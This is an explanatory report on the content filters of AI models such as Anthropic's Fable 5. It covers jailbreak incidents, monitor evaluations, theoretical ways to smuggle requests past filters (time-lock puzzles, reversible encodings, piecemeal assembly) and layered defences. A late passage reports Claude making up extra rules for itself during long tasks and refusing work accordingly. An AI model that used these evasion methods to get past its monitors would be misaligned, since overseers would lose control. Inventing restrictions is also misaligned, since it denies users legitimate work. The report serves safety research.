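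Anthropic also began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. A separate monitor uses Claude to assess conversations after it has answered, but doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the monitor flags 78% of the potentially harmful Fable conversations that a classifier that costs more to run flags, with a false positive rate of 1%. These are Anthropic's figures, and the 78% measures agreement between two automated systems, so it doesn't count harm that both miss.

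### How often the filters triggered

Anthropic said the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure comes from the company's own early data, and no outsider appears to have checked it. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that the filters might block some harmless requests at first.

A filter that flagged one request in 400, or 0.25%, would have five times the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's earlier system. If each session had 20 requests and flags were independent, it would interrupt 4.9% of sessions.

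The average also covers people who never mention biology or security. Users who did, and some who didn't, soon published examples of harmless requests that the filters had flagged. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus, though Fable answered it normally by the time the article appeared.

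Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected similar complaints. The "hello!" case apparently came from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, he reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched models on the first turn of nearly every session. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model receives, including stored memory and files, so something other than the greeting probably set them off, possibly background material from his disease modelling.

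Security staff had a more serious complaint. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed incident response as a benign use, so at least some of these blocks were false positives under its own policy.

Organisations that test models also measured the filters' effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports their results. The table lists these alongside Anthropic's figure.

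| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or sent to Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early user sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because difficult science and programming are far more common in tests than in ordinary sessions. But they show how little a biologist could use Fable at first. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. So the filters must have blocked at least 37% of the questions, all of which were harmless.

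### Fallback in practice

Opus would still have given the user a correct answer to most of those blocked questions. The switch to Opus lowered performance more on Agents' Last Exam, where Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the filters diverted to Opus. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

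Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the arrangement as of autumn 2026. In Claude's apps, the service reruns the blocked request on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus. A user can switch back to Fable, but the flagged text remains in the conversation and may trigger the filter again. Editing the earlier message often helps.

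Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they rewrite it or choose another model. Opus, the substitute model, has its own filters, so it may refuse the request too.

Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API also pay for some blocked requests. When a block comes before any output, they are charged if the biology, distillation or AI-development classifier caused it, but not if the cybersecurity classifier did. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters, and that the categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates, but a researcher whose harmless biology request is blocked this way still pays for it.

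### The filter that users couldn't see

Another measure in the release gave users no notice. Fable's system card, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, described safeguards against using the model to develop competing AI systems (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would make Fable's answer less effective instead of handing the request to Opus, for example by altering the prompt, shifting the model's internal activations or adding a small set of retrained weights. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outsiders could not check that estimate because the measure was designed to be invisible.

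Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. A user who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they would know to do after a refusal. Understanding AI reports that critics feared academic researchers could no longer test the model properly or use it for public-interest research. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". Hidden filters also make false positives harder to find, because users can't report blocks they don't notice.

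Anthropic gave in to criticism on June 10, the day after the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic would now openly send requests for help with training advanced language models to Opus 4.8, as it already did with flagged cyber and biology requests.

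### Amazon's report and the suspension

Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim to have broken the filters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that the hacker had bypassed the model's trained refusals but not the classifiers. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained only public information.

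Researchers at Amazon found a way of presenting a request that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12 it issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

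Anthropic disputed the decision in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It said this standard would prevent any developer from releasing a new advanced model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

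The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic measured this itself, and only on the one technique it had just trained the classifier to recognise. The company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new filters and found them "extraordinarily strong", but it gives none of their results.

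The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this cost without giving a figure for it.

### Was the bypass minor?

Anthropic's main argument is that the bypass gave nobody a new ability. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

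Anthropic also says the request fell within Fable's safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

A margin can also limit what a jailbreak achieves. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, the developer is seriously worried about those above 0.5, and a disguise lowers any score by 0.3. A harmful request that would normally score 0.6 then scores 0.3, so it gets through if the threshold is 0.5 but is blocked if the threshold is 0.1. With the lower threshold, a disguised borderline request that would normally score 0.35 still gets through, but an attacker gains much less from it. Anthropic classes the jailbreaks reported up to the end of June as minor ones that get only borderline requests through, as distinct from narrow harmful jailbreaks,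 which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones.

To show where the margin lies, Anthropic published the four classes into which its classifiers sort cyber requests.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known legitimate users |
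| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, incident response, teaching | Allow, apart from false positives |

Finding flaws that weaker models can also find is low-risk dual use, which supports Anthropic's account of most of what Amazon reported. The exploit demonstration fits that account less well, because writing exploits is in the high-risk class. Anthropic can fairly reply that a demonstration any current model could write helps an attacker very little, but the filter was still supposed to block output in that class.

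How a request to find flaws in code is classified also depends on what other models can do, which changes every few months. A classifier may not be able to tell from the request alone how obscure a flaw the model will find, so it has to judge the answer too or block many ordinary code reviews.

Outside commentators disagreed about how much the bypass mattered. Techzine called it minor "at most" and the government's response disproportionate, though it admitted knowing little about the specifics. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* presents the government's concern as straightforward: a jailbroken advanced model could produce cyberattack tools that reach people who threaten national security.

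The disagreement is partly about which evidence counts. Anthropic judged the bypass by its output, which was unremarkable. An official could reasonably ask what else it might produce, since Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to offer without the filter. The company's comparison with weaker models covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so we can't tell from it how well the same technique would have worked on harder ones. But the government didn't publish evidence that it would have, at least in the letter Anthropic describes, and suspending a widely used product on suspicion alone is a heavy response.

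### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle because the industry had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed one in early July, in a draft it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level is based on its scores on four axes.

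| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools already do the same | It speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
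| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

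Anthropic's examples include an imagined jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Security scanners already detect Log4Shell, so the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and its capability gain is zero. That makes its level 0 regardless of the other axes, even if the technique is public and works on the first try.

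The same jailbreak would have rated higher if it had been used to find the flaw in December 2021, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it then, even though the model's behaviour would have been the same. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic's example of a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates 4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

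Amazon's bypass would probably score 0 on this scale if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. A developer that scores its own failures this way has an interest in finding a weaker model that can do the same thing, so the comparison needs an outside check.

Adding the scores could also give a low total to a jailbreak that exploits one devastating flaw, because the jailbreak is narrow, unreliable and hard to discover. Anthropic's draft therefore lets assessors raise the level for an especially severe output, so the ratings of the most serious cases still depend on individual judgement.

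Techzine warns that a standard based on Anthropic's work could entrench the company's position, and points out that OpenAI is not among the named partners. Developers outside the United States have little reason to adopt the scale, and it can't stop anyone from running an open model without a filter.

### Looser filters from August to November

Anthropic spent the following months reducing the number of blocks. It began with biology, where the filter had caught the most harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own testing. With comments from experts, the team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. Fable could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help with clinical tasks.

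Fable 5 remained mostly unavailable for professional biology. The filter still sent dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. To show why legitimate requests are hard to tell from harmful ones, Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with the early stages of that work could look much like a request for help making a poison.

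Anthropic changed the cyber filter when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. It reports 60% fewer false positives, partly because the filter now allows more. Users could ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. This permitted most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do in June. Anthropic also faced commercial pressure to loosen the filters. A company founder told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

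Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's early results showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. The table shows each change in order.

| Date | Change | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| July | Cyber: more false positives, no figure | – |
| August | Biology: down about 85% | Fallbacks |
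| September | Cyber: down 60% | False positives |
| November | Cyber: down about 60%; biology: down about 40% | Blocks |

These measures aren't strictly comparable, because some blocks are correct. If they were, cyber blocks would have fallen to about 16% of their summer level and biology blocks to about 9%. No outsider appears to have checked these reductions, and only Anthropic has the live traffic needed to do so. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 still passed the request to Opus 4.8 when asked for a plan to secure an application.

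Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's filters are as robust as the previous version's. The published reductions in blocks can't confirm this, because a higher threshold alone would also reduce blocks. Confirming it would require a miss rate measured on the same attacks before and after the change.

While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic also limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. This method doesn't depend on flagging requests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 performs about as well as its Opus 5.5 model in those areas. Unlike the hidden measure in June, this limit is public and applies to every user.

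Suspicion about the hidden measure persisted. In late November, users complained that Claude seemed to obstruct long machine-learning projects. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, and called the failure to tell users about June's restrictions a mistake. He attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Until it fixes this, Anthropic suggests that users ask Claude to review those rules and drop the ones it no longer needs.

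## Can any filter catch everything, and what do developers add to it?

Probably no filter can catch every harmful request without also blocking a great many harmless ones. Two groups of researchers have given theoretical reasons for this, but their proofs concern worst cases and don't predict how often a real filter fails. Developers therefore also monitor accounts, retrain the filter on new failures, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, and loosen the limits for professionals they have vetted.

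### Deciding harm from the text

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that better classifiers alone can't solve the problem. They begin with programs, which language models can read and write. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a user's files. By Rice's theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. So no filter can apply this policy correctly to every program.

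The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. It also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't prove safe would let no harmful program through, but it would also block a lot of ordinary code.

Their next argument holds even for texts of limited length. It concerns an output filter that doesn't receive the request, and it has three premises:

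1. If a text is forbidden, a coded version is forbidden too, as long as the reader can decode it.
2. The model can apply any reversible code that the user describes.
3. The filter doesn't know which codes the user can reverse.

Suppose the model answers, "The garden is open today." Some reversible code would turn a forbidden text into that sentence. The filter can't detect whether the user has the code, so under the first premise it must block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other answer, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

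A real user who doesn't yet know the forbidden text can't choose a code that will turn it into a natural sentence, so the coded answer will usually look strange, and a filter can flag it for that. The proof doesn't account for this difficulty, and it doesn't cover exchange classifiers, which receive the user's instructions about the code as well as the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that users can assemble forbidden content from pieces that a filter permits. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have ordinary uses, so someone could request each one in a separate conversation. They would have to know how to combine the functions, though, which excludes many amateurs.

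Even a filter that allowed only the answers "yes" and "no" could let a forbidden text through, because each answer carries one bit. But a page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 correct answers, and a service that counted requests could easily notice that many.

### A filter weaker than its model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on the difference in computing power between a filter and its model. They assume that:

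- the filter runs much faster than the model;
- the filter has no access to the model's weights or activations while in use;
- harmless prompts vary widely;
- time-lock puzzles exist.

They conclude that there are models for which someone can write harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of work to solve, and using more computers doesn't speed it up. The best-known design, from 1996, relies on repeated squaring:

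solution = the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, r is a starting number and t is the number of squarings. In a small example, n is 77 (7 × 11), r is 2 and t is 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to start with 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 60, and dividing 2¹⁰ by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴, or 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, the maker can quickly create a puzzle that takes a solver a billion squarings.

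In the proof, the puzzle locks a harmful request, which is then hidden in the word choice of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and act on the request, but the filter doesn't, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters, including those with more computing power than the model. The result assumes that an answer's harm becomes apparent only through later effects that neither the model nor the filter has the computing power to work out. Their informal example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending excluding certain kinds of client.

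In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model, plus access to its internals, and that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. These conclusions go further than the theorems, which show that some models defeat weaker filters but not how much computing power a filter for an ordinary model needs.

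### What the proofs leave open

Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, point out that the theorem "does not say that an arbitrary deployed LLM" is already vulnerable. The proof builds a new model around an ordinary one, and the new model searches its prompts for puzzles and solves them. Any user could exploit such a model, but someone would have to build it first. The result therefore matters most to a regulator or customer who has to filter a model they can't inspect, and less to a company filtering its own.

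The theorem also applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. If the model can perform t steps in sequence, the proof covers filters that perform far fewer than t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. For example, if t is a trillion and ε is one half, the filter must perform far fewer than a million steps. Guard models use much less compute than the models they protect, but the gap is not necessarily anywhere near that large.

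Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, attackers stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a reason to take the proofs seriously, but only testing can show how long an attacker would need to find an input that gets past a particular filter, and whether the model's answer would be useful.

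Neither set of proofs covers a filter that reads the protected model's activations. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external guards are the best option for someone without access to the model's internals, but miss a rich source of information. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that activation monitors can often be harder to bypass than text filters.

A filter can still be unreliable even if a proof of its limits doesn't apply to it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested filters on 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same purpose. Google's Gemma 4 answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set four text guards and three activation monitors to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. The table shows how many of the indirect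 requests each guard or monitor caught, split by whether Gemma refused or answered them.

| Monitor | Reads | Recall, requests Gemma refused | Recall, requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% |
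| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% |

The activation monitors did best on requests that Gemma would have refused anyway, and did worse than most of the text guards on requests it answered. Karne found that indirect wording made a request register as less harmful inside Gemma, which made the model more likely to answer and the monitors less likely to flag it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* also found that one such monitor flagged fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused.

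Reading activations didn't remove the weakness here, though these were research probes with fairly simple training. Anthropic trained its production probe differently, and it may do better.

### Layers that fail together

A second filter is less useful if it misses the same requests as the first. The chance that both miss a request is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

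People often multiply the two overall miss rates instead, which is correct only if the errors are independent. In Karne's data, Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered softer versions of them. WildGuard missed 177 of these 344 (51.5%) and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 (44.5%). Multiplying the rates gives 22.9%, so if the errors were independent, the two guards would both miss about 79.

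WildGuard missed 177 requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 44.5% of requests overall. A developer who multiplied their miss rates would expect 79 requests to get past both. But at least 108 requests got past every pair of the seven monitors, at least 37% more than expected for this pair. So gpt-oss-safeguard must have missed at least 61% of the requests that WildGuard missed.

The second monitor also adds false positives. The best pair wrongly flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. When its threshold was lowered to give the same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 requests, only eight more than the pair. With all seven monitors together and the total false positive rate held at 1%, 184 requests got through, more than with gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

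Layers help more when they make different mistakes, as Anthropic found when it combined its probe with a text classifier. A developer can check for this by counting how many harmful examples in a labelled sample get past every layer.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI built a layered pipeline that filtered both input and output, using a general language model prompted with a few examples. It reduced the success of three existing attacks to 0% on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse, but an attack designed for layered defences still succeeded 71% of the time. The pipeline blocked the existing attacks with filters that were allowed to wrongly flag 15% of harmless content, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

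A service can make layered defences harder to attack by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request. But honest developers benefit from knowing why a request failed.

### Watching accounts

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that the institute's automated attack got past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters. The institute recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a classifier that judges each one separately may not be enough.

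The attack required great skill. The institute spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute points out that Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop less skilled attackers. The institute's test accounts were also exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. The classifiers can therefore fail against experts, but the attack might not have worked against the companies' full defences.

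An invented example shows why account monitoring can help. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of an ordinary user's requests. If the errors are independent, only about one user in 5,800 would get five or more false flags in 1,000 requests. Someone testing ways to disguise harmful requests might get five flags in an afternoon. A company could therefore review accounts with five or more flags and rarely bother ordinary users.

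But errors cluster by subject, so a toxicologist could also reach five flags quickly. A person therefore still needs to review each account before a ban. Attackers can spread their requests over several accounts. The company also has to store conversations to find these patterns, which reduces users' privacy.

OpenAI combines its filters with detection that runs after the conversation and with action against abusive accounts. Its September 2026 description of the safeguards around Astra gives no figures for how many attackers these measures stop or how many innocent users they affect. The case for account monitoring therefore relies more on reasoning and the institute's advice than on published results.

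### Retraining, bounties and outside tests

Developers can retrain a filter when a new attack gets through, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported near-complete success against the attacks they retrained on. But the filter's ability to catch attacks that weren't in the retraining data matters more.

Karne found that this depends on the choice of examples. Qwen3Guard originally caught 24% of the held-out requests that Gemma answered. It caught 98% after training on harmful requests in all three wordings, but only 42% after training on the same data without the varied wordings. The guard also did better on outside tests, but it flagged more harmless text. Adding harmless requests with the same range of wordings stopped it from flagging harmless requests that were phrased indirectly, and it still caught 89% of harmful requests.

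In another attempt to reduce false positives, Karne trained the guard on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, taken from a test of over-blocking. This undid all the improvement on the outside tests, because the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign that a request was harmless. Developers who retrain quickly after complaints about blocked requests could cause the same problem and not notice it unless they also repeat their tests for missed harm.

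OpenAI says that it retests its filters against all the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and that a team is available around the clock to investigate new ones. Retesting can show when an old weakness has returned, but not how the filters will handle a new attack.

Bug bounties give developers new failures to train on and give skilled people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of using or selling it. But a bounty that turns up few jailbreaks is weak evidence of safety. Thousands of hours of manual testing had produced only one full success, yet Anthropic confirmed that the AI Security Institute's attack would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

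Independent testers can also look for failures that a company has little incentive to find or publicise. The institute says it has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested over two years, though some safeguards now take more time and expertise to defeat. Its work is therefore better evidence about the strongest attacks than a company's own tests. The work still depends partly on the companies' cooperation, and outsiders can't fully check the result because the institute withheld some details of the attack to prevent misuse.

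Rating jailbreaks by severity would help developers decide which failures to fix first. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common scale, and Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with the same aim.

### Verified access for professionals

Some requests look the same whether they come from a defender or an attacker, so even a more accurate classifier won't distinguish them by their text alone. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend giving trusted and untrusted users different permissions, as access controls do in computer security.

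The odds of harm depend on who is asking. Suppose 2% of public requests for a certain kind of hacking tool come from attackers, compared with 0.01% of requests from vetted security staff. A developer who blocks anything with more than a 0.1% chance of serious harm would block the public requests and allow those from security staff, even though the wording is identical.

OpenAI applies this approach to Astra. It planned to give a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work first, then widen access through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI expected the filters to inconvenience ordinary users more than it ultimately intends, so vetted access is also a way to reduce disruption from false positives.

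Vetting is also imperfect. An attacker might steal a vetted account, or an approved employee might misuse one. Independent researchers and small companies may find it harder than large companies to prove they are legitimate. OpenAI's description doesn't report how often vetted accounts are misused or legitimate applicants are rejected.

### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures protects an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download and run. The filter is a separate program, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out. They can remove an activation probe just as easily, because they control the software that would run it.

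The other additions fail for the same reason. The developer can't ban accounts, monitor conversations, make users install a retrained filter, or make them prove who they are. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still filter its own customers' requests, which is how many businesses use Llama Guard and similar tools. Those filters don't cover the copies that other people run.

Users can also weaken the model's trained refusals by retraining it. Ball and colleagues ran their experiments on modified versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that answer harmful questions when no filter is present.

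Open-weight models also limit what filters on commercial models can achieve. If a downloadable model can give the same dangerous help, a determined user who is blocked on a commercial service can switch to that model. Commercial filters therefore matter most for abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. A developer that wants to keep such an ability out of an open-weight model has to do so before release, because it can't recall downloaded copies.
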